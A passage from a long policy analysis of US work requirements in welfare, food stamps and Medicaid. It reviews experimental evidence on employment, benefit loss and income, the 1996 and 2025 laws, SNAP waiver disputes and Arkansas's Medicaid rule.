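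Education was supposed to make up for its slow start with better jobs later. *Job Search or Basic Education Participation First* (Hamilton and Michalopoulos, 2016) found that 10 to 15 years after people entered the programs, the education group earned slightly more in all three cities ($9,906 against $9,632 a year in Atlanta, for example). None of the differences was statistically significant. No one collected earnings data for years six to nine, so it is not clear which group earned more in total. The education programs cost 40 to 90 percent more to run.

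Their results were weak partly because few people finished with anything to show an employer. Among those who started without a diploma, 17 percent of the education group earned one or its equivalent within five years, compared with 7 percent of the control group. Reading and math scores did not improve at any site that measured them. Hamilton warns against concluding that training is useless, since the few who gained a certificate and then went on to vocational training seemed to do well. These programs rarely sent anyone to college, so we can learn little from them about retraining people who already have a degree and a career behind them, as many people displaced by AI would.

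### Benefits, income and enforcement

All 11 programs reduced the time families spent on welfare, by two to six months over five years, and most cut welfare payments by 15 percent or more. These savings lasted longer than the gains in earnings, which had faded in most programs by the fifth year. Control groups caught up because most welfare recipients eventually find work, so for most people the requirement brought forward a job they would have found anyway. In Grand Rapids, 73 percent of the control group had a job in the fifth year, slightly more than in the job-search program.

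Family income hardly changed because recipients lost about as much in welfare and food stamps as they gained in wages and tax credits. No program raised five-year income by a statistically reliable amount, and four reduced it by 2 to 6 percent. Among those still working after five years, typical pay was $7 to $8 an hour. Hamilton reports few effects on young children but some harmful ones on teenagers. In Riverside, about 4 percent of the control group's adolescent children had repeated a grade, and the programs raised that share by three to four percentage points.

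The government, however, often recovered its money. Portland's program returned $2.83 to public budgets for each dollar of net cost, and the job-search-first programs returned $1.58 on average. The education programs returned less than a dollar. Most of the return came from lower welfare payments, so the families were usually no better off.

Beyond a certain point, harsher enforcement did not get more people to take part. Of the nine programs that monitored attendance closely, the five that sanctioned most often cut the benefits of 38 percent of their enrollees and the other four cut those of 16 percent, but participation was almost the same, at 57 and 58 percent respectively. The two lax programs, in Detroit and Oklahoma City, sanctioned 3 percent of enrollees, and their participation was 45 percent, ten points above the rate at which people took part in such activities on their own. A credible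 obligation seems to have mattered more than frequent sanctions. A typical sanction cut the family's grant by about a fifth, and the most disadvantaged recipients were sanctioned most often.

In Grand Rapids and Riverside, MDRC also tested the obligation by itself. Before the main lottery, it held another and told only the people it selected that they would have to take part in a program. In Grand Rapids, where unemployment was 5.5 percent, this news alone raised average earnings, mostly among people who had worked in the previous year. In Riverside, where unemployment was 11.7 percent, it had no effect on employment, earnings or welfare. The Grand Rapids result is consistent with Kentucky's, where letters to unemployment claimants worked in an extremely strong economy. Two sites are not many, but the comparison suggests that a threat moves people into work only if there is work they can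 get quickly.

Riverside did well despite its high unemployment once it added job clubs, staff and job developers (employees who look for vacancies). Its job-search program raised earnings by 17 percent over five years, and the gain was still statistically significant in the fifth year. Defenders of work requirements can fairly cite this as evidence that a well-run program can help in a weak labor market. However, low-wage jobs turn over often even when unemployment is high, and California's economy recovered during the study. The lottery also cannot show whether the people who got these jobs took them from other jobseekers, which the French counseling experiment was designed to detect. Eleven programs are also too few to separate the effect of unemployment from that of good management, and a pooled study of 59 welfare offices provides better evidence on that question.

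### Portland

The program in Portland, Oregon, had the largest and most lasting effects in the evaluation. MDRC's report on it, *Implementation, Participation Patterns, Costs, and Two-Year Impacts*, covers 5,547 single parents who attended an orientation between February 1993 and December 1994. Local community colleges provided most of the services. Staff made clear that the goal was to get a job, and most people began by searching for one. But caseworkers could first send people who seemed less ready for work to a class or training course, usually for six months or less. They offered preparation for the high school equivalency exam mainly to people who were likely to pass it soon.

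Staff also gave the opposite advice to Riverside's, telling people to hold out for a full-time job with benefits, good prospects and pay about 25 percent above the minimum wage. A rule that punishes claimants for turning down any job would have made this impossible.

Over two years the program raised employment by 11 percentage points and earnings by just over $1,800 per person, or 35 percent. More than one in four of those who would otherwise not have worked got a job. The jobs were also better, with the share of people working full time 13 points higher than in the control group at the end of the period and the share with health insurance through an employer 10 points higher. Welfare spending fell by almost $1,200 per person, or 17 percent, which offset about two-thirds of the gain in earnings before any loss of food stamps. Average income was not substantially higher, but the program helped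 a wide range of people, including those with no diploma, no recent work and at least two years on welfare.

Portland had low unemployment and rapid job growth, its claimants were better educated than most, and Oregon's minimum wage was relatively high. Hamilton points out that other sites in the evaluation also had strong demand for labor but did much less well, which suggests that the program itself was responsible for much of Portland's success. But no experiment randomly assigned Portland claimants to this approach or a different one, so the advice to wait for a good job is a plausible but untested explanation.

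The gains lasted for several years and then faded. *Using In-State Employment Data to Evaluate Workforce Programs* (Van Dok, Miller and Hoynes, 2024) followed the Portland sample for 20 years. Oregon's wage records show higher employment for the program group in most years up to the eighth, but they omit people who work in other states, and Portland is a 15-minute drive from Washington. In national records, the effect on employment disappeared after the fourth year. The effect on earnings lasted until the ninth year. After that, the program group earned about $500 more a year, a difference that could be due to chance. *Do Employment-Related Outcomes Differ Depending on Which Data Source Is Used?* (Van Dok and Schaberg, 2023) found the same discrepancy between Oregon and national records, concentrated in years five to eight.

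The two sets of records differ partly because people in the control group were more likely to work outside Oregon in the years around the 2001 recession. Van Dok and colleagues suggest that steadier jobs in the first years may have tied the program group to Portland, so that people who lost those jobs stayed there instead of following work elsewhere. Employment in both groups fell faster in the recessions of 2001 and 2008 than in other years. MDRC's *Comparing Long-Term Employment and Earnings in Welfare Programs* adds that average earnings over the 20 years were higher in the program group, especially among people with little work history. However, the program did not change the common work patterns, such as steady work or repeated spells without it, or the share of people who followed each one.

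### Unpaid work experience

The programs that did best helped people find ordinary jobs. Other programs made recipients work for their benefits, usually for a public agency or a charity, with hours set by dividing the grant by the minimum wage. At the federal minimum of $4.25 an hour in the early 1990s, a monthly grant of $400 would require about 94 hours of work. MDRC tested such assignments in several places during the 1980s, including San Diego, Chicago and West Virginia. In 1993 its researchers Thomas Brock, David Butler and David Long reviewed the results and found little evidence that unpaid work led to consistent gains in employment or earnings.

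San Diego and Chicago assigned people to unpaid work after a job search had failed, so researchers could measure what the work added to the search. In San Diego the work gave some applicants an additional benefit, but not consistently, and in Chicago it had no clear additional benefit. West Virginia relied almost entirely on unpaid work. Its unemployment rate was the highest in the country for part of the study, and many people there had no job to move on to, even with a good work record. Women in the program were no more likely to find paid work than women in the control group.

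Supervisors generally thought the unpaid work was useful and rated participants about as highly as regular new employees. Most participants considered the obligation fair, although many felt that the agency was getting a bargain. Taxpayers gained somewhat from cleaner parks and better-staffed offices. Anyone who defends work requirements on grounds of reciprocity could therefore count unpaid work as a success, but it is a weak tool for getting people into jobs.

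When welfare recipients do useful work, they may also displace paid workers. New York City ran the largest program of this kind in the late 1990s, with more than 30,000 people working for their benefits at its height. In 1996 the union for the city's transit workers agreed to let welfare recipients clean subway cars and buses in return for a promise of no layoffs. This allowed the transit authority to leave cleaning jobs empty as staff retired or quit, and unpaid workers took over tasks for which the city had been paying wages.

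### The 1996 law

In August 1996 Congress passed the Personal Responsibility and Work Opportunity Reconciliation Act, which replaced AFDC with Temporary Assistance for Needy Families (TANF) and created the three-month food stamp limit. The act barred states from using federal money to support most families for more than five years in a lifetime, though they could exempt up to a fifth of their caseload. States had to require parents to work after at most two years of aid, and many began to stop a family's whole grant if the family broke a rule.

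Each state also had to meet a participation rate, the share of families with an adult on the benefit in which that adult worked or took part in approved activities for enough hours. The target started at 25 percent of all families and rose to 50 percent by 2002, and a single parent with school-age children eventually needed 30 hours a week. The NEWWS programs would have fallen far short of these targets. Hamilton calculated that even in six programs that enforced participation vigorously, only 5 to 10 percent of all families on welfare would have counted in a typical month under a strict definition close to the new law's. Some people were waiting for a course to start, were ill or had a sick child, and others took part for too few hours.

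Most states met the target anyway, because the law lowered it by one percentage point for every 1 percent fall in the caseload since 1995. A state whose caseload had dropped by 40 percent had to reach only 10 percent instead of 50. A state got the same credit whether a mother took a job or gave up on her application, though declines caused by tighter eligibility rules did not count.

The law also changed who paid when need rose. Under AFDC, the federal government had paid at least half of each state's benefit costs, so if a recession added a family with a grant of $400 a month, the state paid $200 or less. Under TANF, each state received a fixed sum, about $16.5 billion a year across all states, and had to pay the whole $400 from that sum or its own budget.

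These provisions went well beyond what the experiments had tested. None of the NEWWS programs had a time limit or withdrew a family's whole grant. MDRC later reviewed experiments in states that had tried time limits and found that the limits did not markedly change the programs' effects on employment. Some of these programs had raised working parents' incomes by letting them keep much of their benefit, but the gains shrank greatly once families reached the limit.

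### What raised single mothers' employment

The number of families receiving cash welfare fell from a peak of about five million in 1994 to about 2.1 million in 2001. The share of single mothers with a job rose from just under 60 percent in the early 1990s to over 70 percent in 2000. Supporters of the 1996 law called it one of the most successful social reforms in American history. But both trends had begun before Congress passed it, and two other large changes came in the same years.

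The first was the Earned Income Tax Credit, which tops up the wages of low-paid parents. Congress voted in 1993 to expand it, and by 1996 a mother with two children received 40 cents for each dollar she earned up to about $8,900, for a maximum of $3,556, up from $1,511 in 1993. The second was the boom, in which unemployment fell to 4 percent in 2000, the lowest rate in three decades, and wages at the bottom rose after years of decline.

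The economists Bruce Meyer and Dan Rosenbaum tried to separate these causes by comparing single mothers with single women without children, who faced the same economy but gained little from the credit. In 2001 they concluded that taxes, chiefly the credit, explained over 60 percent of the rise in single mothers' employment between 1984 and 1996. Early state reforms and cuts in welfare benefits explained much smaller shares. Their data end in 1996, so their study does not measure the effect of the federal law.

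Jeffrey Grogger estimated the effect of time limits by comparing families with children of different ages as states introduced the limits. A mother whose youngest child is 14 will lose her benefit when the child grows up, before a five-year limit can run out, so the limit gives her no reason to change what she does, whereas a mother with a toddler has a reason to save her months of benefits for later. In 2003 Grogger attributed about an eighth of the decline in welfare use since 1993 and about 7 percent of the rise in employment to the limits. He, too, thought the tax credit was probably the most important policy.

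Henrik Kleven challenged that view in 2019 after examining every expansion of the credit since its creation in 1975. Kleven found that only the 1993 expansion came with a clear rise in single mothers' employment. Kleven reasoned that a powerful credit would have had an effect after the other expansions too, and therefore attributed the rise in the 1990s mainly to welfare reform and the boom. Diane Schanzenbach and Michael Strain disputed this in 2021, finding that mothers' employment also responded to other expansions.

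The dispute probably can't be settled exactly, because the causes reinforced each other. The tax credit was worth nothing to a mother who couldn't find a job, and strict caseworkers were more persuasive when employers were short of staff. The credit and the boom seem to have mattered at least as much as the welfare rules, but the experiments make it hard to believe that the rules had no effect. If the law's effect depended on the boom, it should have changed when jobs disappeared in the recession that soon followed.

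### Two recessions

The recession of 2001 was mild, but unemployment climbed from about 4 percent to over 6 percent by mid-2003. The employment rate of single mothers fell by about three percentage points. Even so, the number of families on TANF fell slightly, from about 2.1 million to about 2 million.

The recession that began in December 2007 was a much harder test, with unemployment doubling from 5 to 10 percent in less than two years. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a research group that favors stronger support for poor families, calculated that the TANF caseload grew by only 13 percent between December 2007 and December 2009, while the number of people on food stamps grew by 45 percent. The TANF caseload fell in six states.

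The economists Marianne Bitler and Hilary Hoynes compared this response with earlier recessions. They estimated how much each program grows when jobs are lost by comparing states where unemployment rose by different amounts. In 2010 they reported that food stamps had become more responsive to unemployment since welfare reform, while cash welfare had not and might have become less responsive. With data for the whole downturn, they concluded in 2016 that food stamps and unemployment insurance had expanded much as in the past but TANF had not responded. They also found that extreme poverty rose more in a recession after the reform than before it.

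Bitler and Hoynes's results reflect the whole law, and the work requirement was only part of it. Even without a work requirement, a state with a fixed grant and a shrinking budget had a strong reason to keep people out of the program. The work rules added to the pressure, because each new family that could not find work lowered the state's participation rate. Congress recognized this in 2009 and let states keep the credits they had earned from earlier falls in their caseloads, so that they would not face penalties for taking in more families.

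Unemployment insurance also provided much of the support that cash welfare once had. Congress extended it to as much as 99 weeks in the worst-hit states. But many low-wage mothers had worked too few hours or too irregularly to qualify, and they had the greatest need for a program of last resort.

In 2010 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, estimated that 87 percent of the fall in welfare caseloads between 1995 and 2005 came from lower participation among families who still qualified for TANF. The rest came from families whose incomes had risen too far to qualify. Some of the eligible families did not want to claim, some gave up because of the program's demands, and some did not complete the paperwork. The law therefore screened out many families besides those with good alternatives.

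Pamela Loprest and Austin Nichols of the Urban Institute found that the share of low-income single mothers without work, cash welfare or disability benefits grew from about 12 percent in 1996 to about 20 percent in 2008. Many of these mothers had health problems, little schooling or a young child at home. Most had some support, since they often received food stamps or lived with a partner or relatives. Bruce Meyer and James Sullivan have argued that surveys miss much of the income of very poor families and that single mothers' spending held up better than their reported income. That is a good reason to doubt the most alarming estimates of destitution, but a growing group of mothers had still left the welfare rolls without moving into work.

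### Subsidized jobs in 2009 and 2010

In the stimulus act of February 2009, Congress created a $5 billion emergency fund for TANF, which paid 80 percent of a state's extra spending on cash benefits, one-off payments or subsidized jobs. For a while, the federal government again shared the cost when need rose. States could also serve poor parents and young people who had never received welfare.

Thirty-nine states and the District of Columbia used the money to place about 260,000 people in subsidized jobs, roughly half of them young people in summer work. The jobs paid ordinary wages, and many were with private firms. Mississippi, for example, covered the whole wage for the first two months and then reduced its share in steps, so employers gradually took over the cost of the workers they kept. Workers volunteered for these jobs, so the programs did not test a work requirement. States set up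 paid work quickly, with most of the programs running within about a year.

The Economic Mobility Corporation, a research organization, surveyed employers in several of the programs, and about two-thirds said they had created positions that would not otherwise have existed. If so, at least a third of the subsidies went to jobs that employers would have offered anyway. In Florida, people who had held a subsidized job earned about $4,000 more in the year after the program than in the year before it, compared with an increase of about $1,500 for eligible people the program had not placed. Employers chose whom to hire, so part of that gap probably exists because they picked people who were easier to employ. The gains were larger for the long-term unemployed. The fund expired on 30 September 2010, when unemployment was still above 9 percent, and most states closed or sharply reduced their programs.

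## Food stamps: a time limit with exceptions for places without jobs

The 1996 welfare law also limited how long adults without children could receive food stamps. But it let states suspend the limit in places without enough jobs, an exception that the British job-search test of the 1920s never had. The exception lasted until 2025, so food stamps provide almost three decades of experience with a work requirement that officials could suspend when jobs were scarce.

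### The three-month rule

Food stamp recipients face two work rules. Under the milder one, most adults aged 16 to 59 must register for work, accept a suitable job if offered one, and not quit a job or cut their hours below 30 a week without good reason. According to Benefit Bull, people who break this rule lose their benefits for at least a month. Someone who gets no job offers can usually comply easily.

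The limit of three months in 36 is harsher because people who fall short of 80 hours a month can lose their benefits without having refused anything. It originally covered adults aged 18 to 49 who had no disability and no child in the household, whom officials call "able-bodied adults without dependents". After three months below the required hours, consecutive or not, benefits stopped until the person met the requirement or a new 36-month period began.

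Job-search programs do not satisfy the hours requirement, according to the Food Research & Action Center (FRAC, 2026), an anti-hunger group. FRAC adds that the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), which oversees food stamps, does not require states to offer a training place to everyone the limit covers. Someone who applies for jobs every day in a county where nobody is hiring therefore loses food stamps after three months, unless a charity accepts them as a volunteer or the state finds them a course. Under Britain's Jobseeker's Allowance, a claimant could keep the benefit by searching hard enough.

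### Waivers for places without enough jobs

Some of the Republicans who wrote the limit assumed that jobs would be available. FRAC cites the 1996 House debate, in which John Kasich stressed that the limit was meant to apply when people could find work, and Robert Ney pointed out that states could ask for waivers. Under the law, an area could qualify for a waiver if its unemployment rate was above 10 percent or if it did not have enough jobs for its residents. States chose whether to apply, and USDA approved or denied each request. Waivers usually lasted a year.

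Most of the argument since then has been about the second ground. USDA's regulations accepted several kinds of evidence for it, including a low and falling share of residents with jobs, a lack of jobs in declining occupations or industries, and an academic study describing the area as short of jobs. The most widely used standard was a 24-month average unemployment rate at least 20 percent above the national average. If the national average was 4 percent, an area with 4.8 percent qualified.

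Critics thought it absurd to suspend a work requirement in a county with less than 5 percent unemployment, and they objected that states could combine neighboring counties to make a waiver cover more places. Defenders replied that a county's overall rate understates the difficulty for people covered by the limit, many of whom have little schooling, a criminal record or no car. The relative standard suited a town that had lost its steel mill, because the town's unemployment rate was high compared with the rest of the country. It would have helped less if every county had lost jobs alike.

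USDA (2019) proposed a rule to tighten these standards. The final rule, issued that December, required an unemployment rate of at least 6 percent under the relative standard. According to the National Association of Counties' *USDA finalizes rule expanding SNAP work requirements*, 712 counties, or 76 percent of those that then qualified, would have lost their eligibility. USDA expected nearly 700,000 people to lose benefits, partly because the rule also stopped states from saving up unused individual exemptions. A federal court struck the rule down in October 2020.

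Congress suspended the time limit itself in both severe downturns since 1996 instead of relying on waivers. The stimulus act of 2009 lifted it across the country until September 2010, although Texas and New York City kept their work requirements. Many states then used waivers to keep the limit off for several more years. Peter Ganong and Jeffrey Liebman estimated in 2018 that waivers explained about a tenth of the growth in food stamp participation during and after the recession. Congress suspended the limit again from April 2020 until July 2023. A law passed in 2023 raised the maximum age for the limit from 49 to 54 in stages, and temporarily exempted veterans, homeless people and young adults who had grown up in foster care.

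States brought the limit back at different times after the recession, often in some counties before others. Researchers can therefore compare places with and without it. *Work Requirements Under Review* (Gadwah-Meaden, 2025) does this with ten years of census survey data. The most informative study, however, compares people of different ages in a single state.

### The return of the limit in Virginia

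Virginia had no time limit from 2009 until 1 October 2013. *Employed in a SNAP?* (Gray, Leive and colleagues, 2021) studies the adults without a child or a known disability who were receiving food stamps in September 2013, the month before the limit returned. These people had joined when no limit applied, so the sample includes those whom a limit would have deterred from joining. The study leaves out 23 of the state's 133 counties, which regained a waiver of the limit in 2014 because of high unemployment.

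The limit stopped applying at age 50, and someone aged 51 is otherwise much like someone aged 48. Gray and colleagues therefore compared recipients on either side of the cutoff 18 months later, leaving out people who turned 50 in the meantime. They linked the food stamp records to the wage reports that employers file for unemployment insurance. As a check, they made the same comparison for 2011 to 2013, when no limit applied, and found no difference between the two groups.

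The table gives their main results for people who were on the program when the limit returned.

| Outcome after 18 months | Without the limit | Effect of the limit | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still receiving food stamps | 63.2% | −23.4 points | 1.5 |
| Employed, according to wage records | 27.3% | +1.0 point | 1.3 |
| Employed, or reporting earnings to the benefit office | 34.8% | −0.4 points | 1.4 |
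| Average monthly earnings | $365 | −$12 | $21 |

The limit pushed almost a quarter of these people out of the program. Its effect on employment was too small to distinguish from zero, with a margin of error from a loss of about 1.5 percentage points to a gain of 3.5. Even at the top of that range, nearly seven people would have left the program for each extra person in work. When the researchers also counted newcomers, who left sooner or never joined, they found that the limit reduced participation by 53 percent. Most of that reduction came from people leaving, and only about 15 percent from people who never enrolled.

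Gray and colleagues also looked at who left. The limit removed 56 percent of the homeless people who would otherwise have stayed on the program, compared with 36 percent of everyone else. It removed 41 percent of people with no earnings, compared with 27 percent of those with earnings. People with a recorded history of disability were much less likely to leave, probably because many of them obtained an exemption. In Besley and Coate's model, a work requirement drives away people like Ben, who have a better way to earn money, but in Virginia it mainly drove away people who had no earnings. Those who left without finding work typically lost $189 a month, about two-thirds of their income.

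The time limit removed about 39 percent of recipients both in places with above-average unemployment and in the rest of the state. This would be expected if most people left because they could not or would not meet the work requirement, regardless of how many jobs were nearby. But the sample excluded the counties with the highest unemployment because they had waivers, so the comparison is weak evidence about places where jobs were scarcest.

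The one sign of a gain is that, after 24 months, earnings were higher by roughly $275 to $500 a month in a narrow band of the earnings distribution, close to the $580 that someone makes in 80 hours at the federal minimum wage. An effect should appear there if the rule persuaded people working a few hours to work more. But no such gain was visible six months earlier, and the main data end three months later, so Gray and colleagues treat it as tentative.

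They also estimated that each dollar of public money spent on abolishing the limit would give recipients between 86 cents and $1.35 of value. That is about as much as other programs for poor adults provide, or somewhat more. The higher figure counts the effort people would no longer have to make to meet the rule.

### Studies that found employment gains

In 2021 Timothy Harris reported that the limit raised employment by 1.5 to 1.8 percent. He used the American Community Survey, a large annual Census Bureau survey, to compare areas where the limit applied with areas where a waiver had suspended it. Jeehoon Han used the same survey and found no effect on whether people had a job but some effect on their hours. Three other studies that used the age cutoff found no significant effect on employment, according to Gray and colleagues.

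These studies' results differ partly because they look at different people. Studies that use wage records can follow the people who were on food stamps when the rule changed. The survey studies include many adults who would never claim food stamps, and at most a fifth of the people in their comparison groups did. If the limit raised employment among recipients by three percentage points, a sample in which one person in five was a recipient would show a gain of only 0.6 points. Survey respondents who receive food stamps also often don't report it.

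However, dilution cannot explain why Harris's result differs from Virginia's. More than 70 percent of Harris's comparison group had a job, so a 1.5 to 1.8 percent rise in employment is a little over one percentage point. If all of that gain came from the fifth who received food stamps, their employment must have risen by more than five points, which is outside Virginia's margin of error. Some of the gain may have come from people who stayed off the program because of the limit, or the places with waivers may have had weaker job growth for other reasons. Recipients in other states may also have responded more than those in Virginia.

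The wage records also omit self-employment and cash jobs. *SNAP and Employment* (2025), a review by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank sympathetic to work requirements, emphasizes this weakness. Surveys suggest that between 20 and 50 percent of adults in their prime working years do some informal work. Gray and colleagues tried to allow for this by adding the earnings that people reported to the benefit office, which did not change the result. But if someone left the program and started cleaning houses for cash, those earnings would not appear in either source.

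Another limit of the Virginia study is that its employment estimate applies to people near 50, and a 25-year-old might find work more easily. Participation, however, fell by a similar proportion at every age from 20 to 49. The American Enterprise Institute concludes that the effect on employment ranges from zero to a small gain, with better results among people without a high school diploma and in states with active training programs.

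The think tank also bases its case for the requirement on evidence that food stamps discourage work. Hilary Hoynes and Diane Schanzenbach found that employment and hours fell when counties introduced the program one by one in the 1960s and 1970s, mostly in households headed by women. Chloe East found that access to food stamps in the early 2000s reduced employment among single immigrant women by about 6 percent. But in a state that enforced work requirements between 2012 and 2016, East and Jason Cook found that food stamps had no effect on employment and caused at most a small, brief fall in earnings. The think tank suggests that the requirements had canceled out the disincentive.

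That is possible, but the same result would appear if food stamps did little to discourage work in the first place. The time limit covered only 4 percent of recipients in that state, and the general work rule covered 16 percent. Gray and colleagues favor the other explanation, that people with almost no income stay out of work for reasons that a condition on their food benefits does not change.

The two sides also disagree about what to conclude from *The Disenrollment and Labor Supply Effects of SNAP Work Requirements* (Cook and East, 2024), which found that referring parents to a state job-search program cut their benefits without raising their earnings. The American Enterprise Institute objects that the program, probably Utah's, required very little, and that parents could get out of it by earning a single dollar. If so, the study shows the effects of a weak obligation, but it also shows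 that many parents lost benefits over a condition that was easy to meet, which suggests that they did not understand it or did not deal with the paperwork in time.

Together, the studies provide strong evidence that the time limit removes many people from the program. The limit may also increase employment slightly, but the studies indicate that any gain is much smaller than the number of people who leave.

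### Eighty hours a month in unstable jobs

Many people covered by the limit work, but not steadily. When the limit returned to Virginia, 17 percent of them had a job according to wage records, but they had worked in an average of 32 percent of the months over the previous seven years. Many also find work without facing a time limit. About 19 percent of the people Gray and colleagues followed had a job in September 2013, and 18 months later 27 percent of those aged 50, who were exempt, had one.

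Lauren Bauer, Diane Schanzenbach and Jay Shambaugh reached a similar conclusion in 2018 using national survey data that followed people month by month for two years. Most food stamp recipients who would have to meet a work requirement were in the labor force at some point, but a substantial share would not have consistently met a threshold of 20 hours a week.

Suppose a shop assistant usually works 22 hours a week, or 88 hours in four weeks. Trade is slow, and the manager cuts two of those weeks to 14 hours. The assistant works 72 hours that month and fails the test without having turned down a shift. Someone who receives food stamps for three years and meets the requirement in 32 of the 36 months can still lose benefits in the fourth month they fall short. The regulations excuse some temporary absences, such as an illness, but it is harder to argue that a quiet month at the shop is an absence.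 Employers tend to cut hours like these first when demand falls, so the rule becomes hardest to meet when jobs are becoming scarcer.

### The 2025 law

On 4 July 2025 President Trump signed the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which widened the time limit and removed most of the waivers. USDA's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program Provisions of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act* (2025), a memorandum to the states, lists the changes.

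| | Before July 2025 | Under the 2025 law |
|---|---|---|
| Ages covered | 18 to 54 | 18 to 64 |
| Parents exempt if a child in the household is | under 18 | under 14 |
| Veterans, homeless people and young adults who left foster care | Exempt | Covered |
| Members of Indian tribes and certain other Native Americans | Covered | Exempt |
| Waiver for areas without enough jobs | Available | Abolished |
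| Waiver for areas with high unemployment | Above 10 percent | Above 10 percent |

Alaska and Hawaii can also ask for a waiver where unemployment is at least one and a half times the national rate, which would be 6 percent if the national rate were 4. This option has no expiry date, although some accounts describe it as temporary. A separate exemption covers residents of the two states while their governments prepare to enforce the time limit, and it expires at the end of 2028.

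National unemployment peaked at 10.0 percent during the Great Recession, in October 2009, so the country as a whole would not have passed the 10 percent threshold even then. The threshold would also not capture people displaced by AI who stopped looking for work, because the unemployment rate does not count them. States had relied heavily on the ground for waivers that Congress abolished. FRAC reports that between April and June 2025, six jurisdictions had waivers for their whole territory, 25 had them for some areas, and 22 had none.

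In October 2025 USDA urged states not to ask for the remaining waivers either. It argued that people in areas with high unemployment could still meet the requirement "through other activities", such as volunteering or training. This is the best answer to the objection that people cannot work where there are no jobs, because the rule requires 80 hours of activity, which need not be employment. But it holds only if there are enough volunteer and training places. States do not have to provide them, and a town that has lost its main employer is likely to have fewer charities able to supervise volunteers and more people asking to volunteer.

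Volunteering also has to be recorded and checked. Oregon estimates that the wider time limit will take its staff more than 76,000 extra hours, about 65,000 of them spent verifying documents, according to FRAC. California expects the cost of carrying out the new rules to rise from $8.4 million in one budget year to $78.4 million in the next. Both states used their estimates to ask for money, so the figures may be too high. From October 2026, the federal government pays only a quarter of most state administrative costs, down from half.

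### The lawsuit over ended waivers

When the law passed, many states still had waivers that USDA had approved under the old criteria. On 3 October 2025 the department announced that it would end these waivers early, on 2 November, which affected eighteen states. According to Ballotpedia's *USDA guidance in response to litigation reinstates SNAP benefits for some ABAWDs*, eight cities and several other groups sued on 30 October. They argued that Congress had not authorized the department to cut short existing waivers and that it had not considered the effect on people trying to comply. The next day a federal court in Rhode Island temporarily halted the terminations.

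The department nevertheless treated the waivers as ended until 26 February 2026, when it told states that they would run to their original end dates. This came too late for Nevada. Nevada DHS's *New Federal Work Requirements Affect Certain SNAP Recipients* (2026) reports that the state had sent notices to about 44,700 people and that about 43,000 wrongly lost their benefits on 1 March. Nevada restored the benefits two days later and paid what it owed, but the waiver protected recipients only until the end of April. The plaintiffs could not bring back the abolished ground for waivers, and because USDA had granted waivers for a year at most, the court order delayed the change by only a few months.

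### The proposed rules of November 2026

On 10 November 2026 USDA published a proposed rule that would write the 2025 changes into its regulations and add others. Most of the changes to who must work are already law and apply whether or not the department adopts the rule. USDA is accepting comments until 10 December.

The department announced a second proposal at the same time, and press reports often discuss the two together. The second proposal would stop states from treating households as automatically eligible because they receive certain other services (Henderson 2026, *USDA Proposes Ending SNAP Eligibility Shortcut In 46 States*). USDA estimates that 6.3 million people would lose benefits as a result in 2029. This estimate covers only the eligibility proposal, not the work rules.

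### The fall in enrollment

In July 2025, when the new law took effect, about 41.6 million people received food stamps. A year later the number was about 36.1 million, according to preliminary USDA data in EconoTimes' *U.S. SNAP Enrollment Falls 13.3% as New Law Expands Work Rules* (2026). It fell again in August, to about 35.8 million. Unemployment stayed near 4 percent, so a sudden improvement in the job market cannot explain the 5.5 million drop.

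People agree on the size of the fall but disagree about how much of it the work rules caused. Before most of the fall had happened, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the cost of legislation, expected the new work rules to reduce participation by about 2.4 million people over ten years, according to Fox Business' *New SNAP work requirements take effect in more states under Trump-backed law*. About a third of those people were adults without dependent children, and roughly 300,000 lived with children aged 14 or older. Even if all 2.4 million had already left, they would account for less than half of the fall.

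The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Congress Must Delay SNAP Cost Shift to Stanch SNAP Participation Losses* (October 2026) attributes much of the rest to a different part of the 2025 law. From October 2027, states will have to pay up to 15 percent of the cost of benefits, depending on how often they pay the wrong amount. The center argues that many states are already demanding more paperwork to reduce their error rates. CBO assumed that this provision would have no effect until it began. It forecast that average participation would fall by 2.8 million in fiscal 2026 from the year before, but the center calculates that the drop will be about 4.5 million.

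About two million children lost benefits, which supports this explanation. The time limit applies to adults, and a parent who exceeds it loses only their own share of the household's benefit. Some parents may have stopped claiming altogether because the remaining amount was not worth the trouble, but that seems unlikely to account for two million children. Other changes in the law, such as tighter rules for immigrants, also removed some people.

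The work rules could still explain some of the decline beyond CBO's forecast. Gray and colleagues found a fall in participation at least twice as large as earlier studies had, so forecasts based on the older evidence could be too low. The two causes also overlap, because a state that fears paying for errors has a reason to check work hours more strictly. Someone who leaves the program because a payslip is missing could be counted under either cause.

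To settle the question, researchers would have to link each state's food stamp records to its wage records, as Gray and colleagues did in Virginia, and separate the newly covered groups, such as 60-year-olds and parents of teenagers, from recipients who are not subject to the work rules. They could again compare people just under and just over the age limit, now 65, although many people that age are retiring anyway.

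## Medicaid: proving work to keep health insurance

Until 2018, no state had made Medicaid coverage for poor adults depend on work. The federal government and the states jointly fund this health insurance program, and the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) oversees it. According to CMS (2026), Medicaid covered about 82.4 million people in fiscal 2025. Roughly 20 million of them were in the "adult group", which the Affordable Care Act of 2010 allowed states to add. This group consists of people aged 19 to 64 with incomes up to 133 percent of the poverty level. Medicaid pays doctors and hospitals, not the enrollee, so a healthy person who loses it may not notice for months.

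### Arkansas, New Hampshire and Georgia

In March 2018 the first Trump administration used its power to approve Medicaid experiments to let Arkansas try a work requirement. From June the state required enrollees aged 30 to 49 to spend 80 hours a month on work, study, volunteering or, up to a limit, job search. It excused parents living with a child under 18 and people too ill to work. People whose earnings or exemption already appeared in state records did not have to report. Everyone else had to enter their hours on a website each month. The site closed every night from 9 p.m. to 7 a.m., and the state did not take reports by telephone until December. Anyone who did not meet the requirement in three months of a calendar year lost coverage until the following January.

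By the end of 2018, just over 18,000 people had lost coverage, about a quarter of those subject to the rule. A federal judge stopped the requirement in March 2019, finding that the government had not properly considered how many people would lose their insurance.

Benjamin Sommers of Harvard and several co-authors measured the effects by comparing telephone surveys of low-income adults from 2016 and late 2018, in Arkansas and in three nearby states without such a rule: Kentucky, Louisiana and Texas. Among Arkansans aged 30 to 49, the share with Medicaid or subsidized private insurance fell from 70.5 to 63.7 percent between the two surveys, and the share with no insurance rose from 10.5 to 14.5 percent. Relative to the changes in other age groups and the other three states, the uninsured share rose by about seven points, though given the margin of error, the rise could have been anywhere from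 under one point to almost 14.

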